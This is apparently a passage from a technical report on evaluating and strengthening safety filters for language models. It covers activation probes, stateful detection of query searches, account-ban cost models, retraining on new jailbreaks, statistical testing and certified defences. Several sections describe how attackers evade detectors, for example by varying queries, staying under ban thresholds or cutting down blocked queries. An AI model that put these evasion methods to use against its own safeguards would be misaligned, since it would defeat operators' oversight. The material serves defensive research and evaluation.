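Young suggests that smaller models may generalise better because they memorise less of their training data. Llama Guard's results have a simpler explanation. The 1B model blocked far more prompts of every kind, including more than a third of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy rewards this overblocking because about 65% of the test prompts were harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 64.7%, better than all four of these models. A fair comparison of the two Llama Guards would need thresholds at which both block the same share of harmless prompts.

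The ShieldGemma models blocked similar shares of harmless prompts, so the smaller one may really have been better on this test. But its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded its instructions, a much wider gap than the 7.7 points between the two models. The prompts were also all static, so the test can't show which model of a pair would be harder for an adaptive attacker to fool.

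### A tiny filter that reads a large model's activations

A linear probe is smaller than any of these classifiers, but it doesn't have to understand the text by itself. It reads the activations that the protected model has already computed. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the probability of harm at token t is

p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

where ψ_t is a list of the model's activations at that token, from all its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

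For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe has about 188,000 weights, less than 1% of the 22 million parameters advertised for the smaller Llama Prompt Guard 2. Running the probe takes about 377,000 multiplications and additions per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe raises a problem, because each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same friendly question. If training gave every token equal weight, it would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that opening, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token the weight

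exp(z̄_t) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k)

where z̄_t is the probe's average logit over the latest 16 tokens. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, and training corrects it strongly. Averaging over 16 tokens also stops a single odd token from triggering a refusal.

Researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, none of them from people whose attacks had appeared in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than they did. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

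Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe could catch some attacks that the classifier missed, and an attacker has to fool both.

Ball and colleagues' theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to a probe. If the protected model decodes a hidden request, the decoded meaning may show up in its activations. But the model may decode the request only while writing its reply, which is too late for a probe that scores only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues' probe keeps scoring during the reply, and an attack counts as stopped in the 1.4% figure if the probe flagged it at any point. A probe used only as an input filter would probably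 let more attacks through.

The 1.4% is also a static result, because the red-teamers had written their attacks against other systems. People later attacked the full cascade that contains a probe, but those attacks don't show how well a probe would do alone. An attacker with white-box access could compute gradients through the protected model and the probe together, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat a detector that read an image classifier's hidden layers.

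## Can the defender detect the search instead of the single input?

An attacker searching for a way past a filter usually sends many similar requests, and the filter blocks many of them. A single blocked request could be a false alarm, but thousands of near-copies show that someone is searching. Stateful detection looks at a user's sequence of queries rather than at each one alone, so it could stop an attacker before the search succeeds. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers.

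### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that keeps a history of each account's queries. It handles a new image in four steps:

1. A neural network called the similarity encoder turns the image into a list of 256 numbers. Its developers trained it to give nearly the same list for an image and for a rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
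2. The detector finds the 50 images in the account's history with the closest lists and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.
4. The operator closes the account and clears its history.

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two decision-only attacks. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but the Boundary Attack set off 288 alarms in about 14,700 queries, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts to alter one image. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks set off an alarm about every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

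Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the detector. Their best method used another neural network to alter each query so that the queries looked different from each other but the classifier still gave them the same labels. This attack succeeded on 76% of images and set off 97 alarms on average. An attacker with a single account could also avoid alarms by waiting for old queries to drop out of the history, but attacking one image this way would take more than a year if the operator kept queries for 100 hours.

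### Comparing queries across accounts

Closing accounts does little against someone who can easily open more. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each query with recent queries from all accounts, and rejected any that matched instead of closing the account. Such a comparison has to be fast, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values to coarse steps of 50 brightness levels, which removes most tiny changes.
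2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. It combines each run with a secret random value and computes a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Two images match if their fingerprints share more than 25 hashes. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it replaces about a third of a hash in the fingerprint. The attacker can't work out which runs determine the fingerprint without the secret value. The operator replaces this value whenever it clears the stored fingerprints, for example once a day.

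In tests with five attacks on four image tasks, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries. It flagged at least 95% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it flagged 62% to 95%. When it rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false positive rate was below 0.1%. The detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of queries in the same kind of test, because it cleared the history after each alarm. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded at least 78% of the time.

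Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about Blacklight. One who stopped after each rejection and waited for the daily reset would have needed about three years. Another knew every setting except the secret value and altered each query just enough to avoid a match. After 533 queries, these alterations added up to more distortion than the attack allowed. Li and colleagues considered this attack impractical, but the margin was small because HopSkipJumpAttack needed a median of 957 queries on these images without Blacklight.

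### Attacks that adapted to the detectors

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six known attacks to Blacklight and two similar detectors that reject queries. This raised the success rates of the best attacks from close to 0% to almost 100%. On CIFAR-10, one attack needed about 1,500 queries with Blacklight, compared with about 900 without a detector. At the prices of commercial image services, the extra queries cost at most about $18 per image.

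The attacks worked because the attacker could learn something from every rejection about which queries the detector treated as similar. With Blacklight, the attacker lost only one query per rejection and could collect many rejections. Losing an account each time is a bigger setback, but newer attacks needed so few queries that this hardly mattered. Feng and colleagues got past the account-closing detector using only 2 to 21 accounts per image, depending on the attack.

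Making Blacklight stricter did little to stop adapted attacks. A threshold that raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% still let every adapted attack succeed more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with another detector left attack success rates between 63% and 95%.

There is less evidence on text, although researchers used this kind of fingerprint to find copied text and spam long before Blacklight. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight could reduce the success rate of a word-replacement attack on a BERT classifier from 100% to 0%. In a preliminary test, an adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time. It had to change 20% of the words on average, but someone writing a jailbreak can often change far more.

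### Why blocked queries cost more

Most research on query attacks counts all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that an attacker should care much more about the ones that the filter blocks, since these can lead to a suspended account. They define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_blocked × c_blocked

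where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_blocked is how many of them the filter blocks, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_blocked is the extra cost of a blocked one. Facebook allowed users to upload 1,000 photos to an album but restricted accounts after seven violations. From rules like these, the researchers estimated that a blocked query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one that passes.

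By this measure, existing attacks were wasteful. On ResNet-50, the network blocked 54% of the queries from the main version of HopSkipJumpAttack and 84% of those from the Boundary Attack. (ImageNet has no forbidden images, so the researchers counted a query as blocked if the network still gave it the original label.)

Many attacks look for the decision boundary by bisection, and about half of those queries are blocked. Suppose there are 10,000 small steps between an allowed image and a blocked one. Bisection finds the boundary in about 14 queries, of which about seven are blocked. An attacker who starts from the allowed image and moves one step at a time may need 10,000 queries, but only the last is blocked. As a compromise, the attacker can jump 100 steps at a time until a query is blocked, then search that last stretch one step at a time. This needs at most about 200 queries, two of them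 blocked. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same solution, in which someone with only a few eggs has to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

With changes like these, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also tested a commercial detector of explicit images, which blocked 172 of the 225 queries the ordinary attack needed, but only 79 of the 311 the modified attack needed. If an operator restricted accounts after seven blocks, the modified attack would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

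For attacks that limit the total distance between two images, the most careful versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries overall to achieve these savings. Debenedetti and colleagues think these attacks may not be worthwhile against a real service.

The trick also requires moving smoothly from an allowed input to a blocked one, which is rarely possible with text. An attacker who instead tests random changes near the boundary learns most when the filter blocks about half of them, so it is reasonable to assume a block rate of about half for such a search.

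### An invented example of account bans

Suppose an attack on a text filter needs 600,000 queries, slightly fewer than AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers. The filter blocks half of them, and the operator closes an account after 50 blocks. The attacker then needs

600,000 × 0.5 / 50 = 6,000 accounts.

The table shows how this changes with the block rate and the ban rule. All the numbers are invented, including the account prices.

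| Share of queries blocked | Blocks before an account closes | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 per account | Cost at $5 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 6,000 | $600 | $30,000 |
| 90% | 50 | 10,800 | $1,080 | $54,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 600 | $60 | $3,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 30,000 | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 600 | $60 | $3,000 |

At ten cents per account, the ban in the first row adds only $600 to the attacker's costs, which may be little to someone who can reuse or sell a universal attack. At $5 per account, the same ban adds $30,000. An operator can therefore gain as much by making accounts harder to get, for example by requiring a payment card or phone number, as by making the ban rule stricter.

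A strict rule also affects honest users. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day to a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% collects 50 blocks in about 500 days, or in about 50 days if the rate is 1%. A sensible operator would therefore count only recent blocks, such as those in the past 30 days. But an attacker with 500 accounts who kept each one to 49 blocks a month could complete all 300,000 blocked queries in about a year without losing an account.

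### Looking at many accounts together

An operator can make both strategies harder by looking for signs that one person controls many accounts, such as a shared payment card or long passages of identical text. Davies and colleagues recommend such batch-level monitoring, which examines many requests together. They suggest combining several kinds of evidence, running some checks in real time and others afterwards, and accepting that some individual attacks will get through.

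AISI did not test how well an operator could detect the search. It ran the search on accounts exempt from bans, so the experiment doesn't show how far an ordinary attacker would have got. A search that produces hundreds of thousands of blocked requests in a short time should be easy to notice if it comes from a few accounts. Results on image detectors suggest that it would be harder to notice if the attacker knew what the operator was looking for and varied the requests to avoid it. Linking accounts can also connect legitimate users by mistake, since employees of one company may share a network address and a prompt template.

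### Hidden scores, rate limits and random verdicts

Hiding the filter's scores makes these defences more effective because it lengthens the search. Suppose an attack that uses scores needs 2,000 queries, and the filter blocks all of them. If the operator bans each account after 50 blocks, the attacker needs 40 accounts, compared with 6,000 for the decision-only search above. Hiding scores gives the operator many more chances to notice the attacker, unless the attacker can get similar scores elsewhere.

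Rate limits slow an attacker who has few accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 600 days to make 600,000 queries, while 100 accounts would need six days. Commercial limits can be much looser. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute, enough for 600,000 in less than six hours. If the operator also closes accounts after 50 blocks, each account in the hypothetical attack lasts only about 100 queries, so a limit of 1,000 a day makes no difference.

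An operator could also make the verdict partly random, so that the attacker can't tell from a single query whether a change to the prompt helped or the result was luck. An attacker needs roughly 200 queries per prompt to distinguish one that passes 50% of the time from one that passes 60%. This can make a search much longer, but attackers can still average over repeated queries, as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat randomised image defences.

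Random verdicts also cause errors. If a filter reverses 1% of its verdicts at random, it blocks 1% of the harmless requests it would have allowed and allows 1% of the harmful ones it would have blocked. Someone who sends the same forbidden request 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting it past the filter at least once, without any search. Feng and colleagues point out the same problem with detectors that answer suspicious queries with random labels, because a random label may be the incorrect one the attacker wants.

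Switching between filters avoids some of these errors. Davies and colleagues report that in Anthropic's preliminary analysis of their attack, choosing randomly between two similarly trained classifiers seemed to improve robustness, even though the attack could beat each one separately. An attacker who beats only one of the two still gets through about half the time, so switching helps most against someone who needs many successes in a row. The same analysis suggested that linear probes may be harder for this attack to beat than classifiers that take text as input.

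### Retraining on newly seen attacks

Operators can also change the filter after they discover an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from very few examples. They used Llama Guard 2 to protect three language models from six types of jailbreak.

For each type of jailbreak, the researchers took one successful example and had another language model try up to 1,000 times to write similar ones for different harmful requests. They fine-tuned the guard model on these and on harmless prompts, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same. The success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as those with a different encoding or framing, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

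Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the guard model only on repeated copies of the original jailbreaks, the average attack success rate across both sets was 12%. With the generated examples, it was about 1.3%. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to block, worked well on the same types of jailbreak but much less well on altered versions.

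These results show that a small filter can quickly learn to recognise a new type of attack, but the altered versions were still static attacks chosen in advance, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to exploit it. The filter can also be trained only on attacks that the operator notices, and the researchers assumed that the operator could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, for instance with a check too slow to run before the user sees the reply.

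Rapid retraining helps most when a single successful attack does little harm, or when the attacker needs a long series of answers and the operator can act before it is complete. It helps much less when one reply or agent action can cause serious damage.

Later work has had similar limits. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model on its own earlier failures. When a separate classifier finds a request suspicious, the guard model writes instructions that steer the protected model towards a safe answer. With Qwen-7B as the protected model, this reduced the success rates of five attacks from 40–59% to about 8% or less. However, these attacks were built against the unprotected model, so they could not adapt to the guard.

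Retraining may also help against automated searches. In Anthropic's preliminary analysis, training a classifier on successful results of AISI's attack seemed to help it recognise others it hadn't seen. An attacker could run the search again on the retrained classifier, but would have to pay for the queries again and replace any accounts that were closed.

### Attacks that leave little or no trail

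None of these defences can detect a search that the attacker runs offline, on a public copy of the filter or on a surrogate. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector could not catch such attacks and combined it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of two transfer attacks from 59% and 74% to about 15%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

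Privacy rules can also prevent an operator from keeping the records that stateful detection needs. Chen and colleagues mention the privacy risk of storing users' queries for longer than necessary. Blacklight reduces this risk by storing hashes instead of images, but an operator that isn't allowed to keep any record of past requests has nothing to compare a new request with. It also couldn't easily collect new jailbreaks for retraining.

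Some attackers succeed too quickly for a ban to stop them. When Nasr and colleagues' search program got past a filter, it typically needed fewer than 50 queries. In a typical case, a ban after 50 blocked queries would not have closed any account, and with a ban after ten, the attacker would have needed at most five accounts.

Prompt injection adds another difficulty because the person who writes the attack usually isn't the one who sends it to the filter. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page and the filter blocks them, the block appears in the records of the user whose agent visited the page. Closing that user's account would punish the intended victim, and the attacker could still change the page and wait for the next visitor.

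## How should a claim of robustness be tested and reported?

A developer who reports that a filter stopped 99% of attacks has told operators very little, unless the report also gives the attackers' access, their number of tries and the share of harmless inputs the filter blocked. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explained how to test such claims, mainly for image classifiers. Adapted to an input filter, the procedure has six steps:

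1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget.
2. Fix the threshold at a stated false positive rate on realistic traffic.
3. Attack the filter with white-box access, then score access, then decision-only access, and finally through a surrogate.
4. Count an attack as successful only if the protected model then does what the attacker wanted.
5. Check the attack programs for faults, have people attack the filter too, and read the results.
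6. Report the success rate for each kind of access and each budget, with its margin of error.

### The threat model and the threshold

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness may be impossible to disprove. Anyone who later tries to refute the claim must also stay within its threat model. If a developer claims that a filter withstands 1,000 queries, an attack that needs 50,000 is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

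For images, the threat model usually limits how far the attacker may change each pixel. Text has no such natural limit, because an attacker may rewrite the whole prompt, so the threat model has to limit the attacker's resources instead, such as queries, computing time, accounts and hours of work. The defender may also assume that the attacker lacks some secret, but Carlini and colleagues accept this only if the defender can easily replace the secret and queries can't reveal it. A fresh random number for each query meets both conditions, unlike a filter's weights.

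The tester sets the threshold before any attack, because a filter can stop every attack by blocking everything. Setting it precisely takes a lot of harmless traffic. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 5,000 harmless requests produce about five false alarms, and five alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%. With 100 alarms in 100,000 requests, the range narrows to 0.08–0.12%. (These are 95% intervals. Ranges calculated this way include the true rate at least 95% of the time.)

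Testers should measure the false positive rate on requests from the service that will use the filter, because the rate can differ greatly between kinds of traffic. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers of defences that reject inputs publish the error rates at every threshold, which would help operators who want a different setting.

### From the most access to the least

White-box attacks come first because an attacker with the weights can do everything a weaker attacker can, including running the filter on their own computer and querying it as often as they like. The white-box result should therefore be the best that any method achieves, including searches that use no gradients. This is especially important for text, where Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend searching over the text directly.

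The tester then removes access to the weights, then the scores, and finally the queries, keeping the same targets throughout. For the last test, the surrogate should be as similar to the real filter as possible. Carlini and colleagues suggest a model trained on the same data, and say that attacks built on several models at once transfer better. If the filter started from a public base model, an obvious surrogate is that model fine-tuned on public collections of attacks.

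At each level of access, the tester should combine the results of all the attacks, target by target. If one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 targets and another succeeds on a different 40, each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who runs both succeeds on 80%.

A disguised request should count as a successful attack only if it also gets a useful answer from the protected model. If 80 of 200 disguised requests pass the filter and the model usefully answers 30 of them, the filter missed 40% but the attack success rate is 15%. It makes sense to report both figures, since the operator may later switch to a protected model that understands disguises better.

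An automated attacker can also drift from its goal. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, used a language model to write jailbreaks. Unless explicitly told to keep to the original goal, the attacking model would soften requests, for example by asking for a rebuttal of a harmful position instead of an argument for it. The protected model then complied, but its answer was harmless.

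### Checks on the attack program

A failed attack may only mean that the attack program is faulty. Carlini and colleagues list results that a working attack should produce, some of which are in the table.

| Expected result | Likely problem if it doesn't appear |
|---|---|
| White-box attacks do at least as well as query-only and transfer attacks | The gradients are misleading |
| Many small steps work better than one large step | The program takes steps of the wrong size |
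| Allowing larger changes raises the success rate | The search has a fault |
| With no limit on the changes, the attack always succeeds | The search has a fault |
| Doubling the number of steps brings no further success | The program stopped too early |
| A guided search beats random changes | The guidance is useless |
| The attack works on a similar model without the defence | The attack was never effective |

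The tester should compare white-box and query-only attacks on each target as well as on average. If a query-only attack succeeds on a target where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack can be improved. This can happen even when the defence is robust. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a query-only attack based on random search. It reduced the accuracy of a robust digit classifier to 92.58%, lower than a white-box attack had managed, even though many researchers had attacked the classifier with full access.

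The check with no limit on changes works on images because an attacker who may change each pixel by half its range can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. For a text filter, the equivalent is to let the program replace every word, so it could turn a blocked prompt into a harmless question. If the program still can't get past the filter, it isn't searching properly.

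If a filter's verdicts are partly random, Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking a version with the random choice held fixed. If the attack fails even on that version, the attack itself is probably faulty. They also recommend trying any new attack on a model known to be weak. But they warn testers not to follow their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check.

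### Does a secret filter need white-box tests?

White-box tests are useful even if the operator keeps the weights private and expects no attacker to obtain them. NIST says white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but researchers study them to measure how a system performs against the worst possible attacker. A filter that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who can only query it, but the reverse isn't true. Weights can also leak, and a good surrogate model can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the real weights. Query-only attacks have needed fewer queries over the years, and white-box tests allow for further improvement in those attacks.

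There is also a good case for testing with the access and constraints that real attackers have. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that a test of a spam filter whose attackers lack access to the model should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. White-box tests don't measure the protection that account bans or rate limits provide, and if every available filter fails them, they do little to help an operator choose between filters.

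The operator needs an estimate of the time, money and skill an attack takes. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could use such an estimate. Red-teamers estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards, and the developer enters that estimate into a quantitative model of how much the AI assistant would help people who want to misuse it.

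But such estimates go out of date. Before 2026, a tester might reasonably have assumed that decision-only attacks on the best filters needed skilled people. AISI then published an automated attack whose queries cost $330. A developer should therefore test both with the access that real attackers have and with white-box access. The first result should be the headline figure, with the white-box figure beside it to show how much worse the result could get.

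### People and automated judges

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and found that those with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Passing a static test is therefore little evidence that a filter is robust. The test is still a quick way to check a filter after retraining, since a filter that fails it is certainly weak.

Similarly, a failed automated search doesn't show that no attack exists. People beat the search program on the scenarios that both tried, so Nasr and colleagues recommend also using human attackers and giving them full details of the defence. They also advise academic developers to attack their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to make the defence easy for others to query.

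Releasing the code and the trained model saves outsiders a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues say that the researchers in the 2018 study of nine image defences spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

The program that decides whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 10 real successes, and an automated judge wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes. It then reports about 20 false successes, twice the number of real ones. A search that tries to raise the judge's score makes this worse, because it may find attacks that fool the judge instead of the filter. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers should also read a sample of the failures, in case the judge missed real successes.

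### What the counts can show

Suppose 300 attacks all fail. If each attack independently has the same chance p of success, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p reaches about 1%, so the tester can rule out higher success rates with 95% confidence. In general, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

This limit applies only to attacks like those tried. If the 300 tries were old jailbreaks, it doesn't apply to a program that searches for the filter's weaknesses. The tries may also not be independent. If they were ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and all rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, there were effectively only 30 tries, and the upper limit is about 10%.

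Even a very low success rate may be too high against a persistent attacker. With a 0.1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Random tests are also unlikely to find very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker looks for failures deliberately.

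When successes are rare, the tester can model their number with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The lower end of the 95% interval is the expected number of successes that would give a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed. The upper end is the expected number that would give a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. The table applies this method to two of Anthropic's classifier systems.

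| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals overlap from 10.0 to 28.1, so both systems could have a rate of, say, 15. But two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, so it helps to compare them directly. The second test had 22% of the combined queries. If the two systems had equal rates, it would produce at most one of the 14 discoveries about 15% of the time.

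The apparent improvement could therefore easily be luck. If testers kept finding vulnerabilities in the newer system at the same rate, they would need roughly 1.6 million queries before the intervals stopped overlapping. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because queries from one person aren't independent and a single skilled attacker may find several vulnerabilities.

### Success after one try and after ten

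Bayoumi and colleagues show what a test with a stated query budget can add. They protected two small open models by changing the prompt, with or without a check on the reply. For each of 300 harmful goals, they first tried one fixed prompt from a benchmark, then let a language model make up to ten attempts, reading the reply after each one. The table gives the attack success rates, most of which could be off by about five percentage points.

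| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, up to ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder after the user's text | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's text marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, with a check on the reply | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

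On Llama, the two simple defences looked equally good against fixed prompts, but after ten attempts one let through almost twice as many attacks as the other. An operator who saw only the fixed-prompt results might have chosen the weaker one.

Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts. Against the strongest defence, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11 of 100 sampled goals and the adaptive attacker on 48. When the researchers hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed, it still succeeded on 41.

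A tester should also measure success at each budget instead of calculating it from a single try. On the unprotected Qwen model, the success rate rose from 34% after one try to 74.3% after ten, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 98%. Some goals are much harder than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one tend to fail together.

Bayoumi and colleagues first planned to apply the prompt changes only to requests that a classifier flagged. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design. They dropped the classifier and applied the changes to every request instead. But the strongest defence also raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, although these prompts came from a set designed to look harmful.

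The study used the same automated judge to stop the search and to count successes, which is a weakness. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons, since the judge scored every condition. But over ten attempts, a judge that wrongly accepted 2% of failed replies would record a false success on up to 18% of goals. Serious attackers can also make far more than ten attempts. All eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours on one consumer GPU, so many developers could run more attempts in their own tests.

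### Randomised smoothing

Passing these tests means only that they found no successful attack. A proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has invented. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for image classifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and uses the most common label.

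Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. If the most common label has probability p_A and the second most common has p_B, no change to the image smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

R is a Euclidean distance. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With only two labels, such as "blocked" and "allowed", the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5, R is 0.64 when 90% of the noisy copies get the same label and 1.16 when 99% do.

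The proof for two labels looks for the classifier that would help the attacker most. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that give the original label to a share p_A of the first cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the second has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, the share is still

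Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). No other classifier can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any neural network, however large.

The guarantee takes a lot of computing because nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds for a large photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified distance is only about 3.8σ. It would be 2.5σ with 1,000 copies, so using 100 times as many copies increases the distance by about half.

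Of the photographs, each with 1,000 possible labels, 49% received a correct label that was certain to withstand changes up to a distance of 0.5. The share was 12% at a distance of 3.0, which needed more noise. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

### Erase-and-check

Words don't allow small amounts of noise as pixels do, so text needs a different method. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed one for attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt. In its simplest form, it works like this:

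1. Run the filter on the prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of it. One of the shortened versions that the procedure checks is then exactly P, so the procedure blocks the attack whatever the added tokens are. It is therefore certain to catch at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches without an attack.

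If the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere, the procedure has to erase more combinations. The table shows how many shortened versions there are of a 100-token prompt.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Maximum added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,750 |
| Scattered anywhere | 20 | More than 10²⁰ |

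Kumar and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 and with DistilBERT, a small model they fine-tuned as a filter. Llama 2 flagged 92% of harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set. With DistilBERT on an A100 GPU, the method took about 0.3 seconds per harmless prompt to check for one adversarial block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to check for six scattered adversarial tokens.

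A white-box search got every harmful prompt past the bare DistilBERT filter by adding 12 tokens. Erase-and-check with d = 20 guarantees that no search can succeed that way.

But the guarantee covers only the addition of up to d tokens. An attacker can instead reword, translate or encode the request, or add more than d tokens. Many of the attacks that defeated real filters used these methods, including the prompt injections written as ordinary office messages. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself for future work. The guarantee also doesn't help with a harmful prompt that the filter misses even without added tokens.

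False alarms are another drawback, because each extra version of a prompt is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it wrongly blocked about 2% of harmless prompts with DistilBERT and 3% with Llama 2. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, a 2% rate would block 200,000 of them.

Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still caught more than 90% of attacks, in under 0.03 seconds. But it has no guarantee, and the attacks in that test targeted the filter alone, not the new procedure.

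### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is a guide for companies that develop the most advanced models. It recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally with the attackers and assumptions considered.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the protection effective over time.
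3. Collect evidence from red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders gather or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

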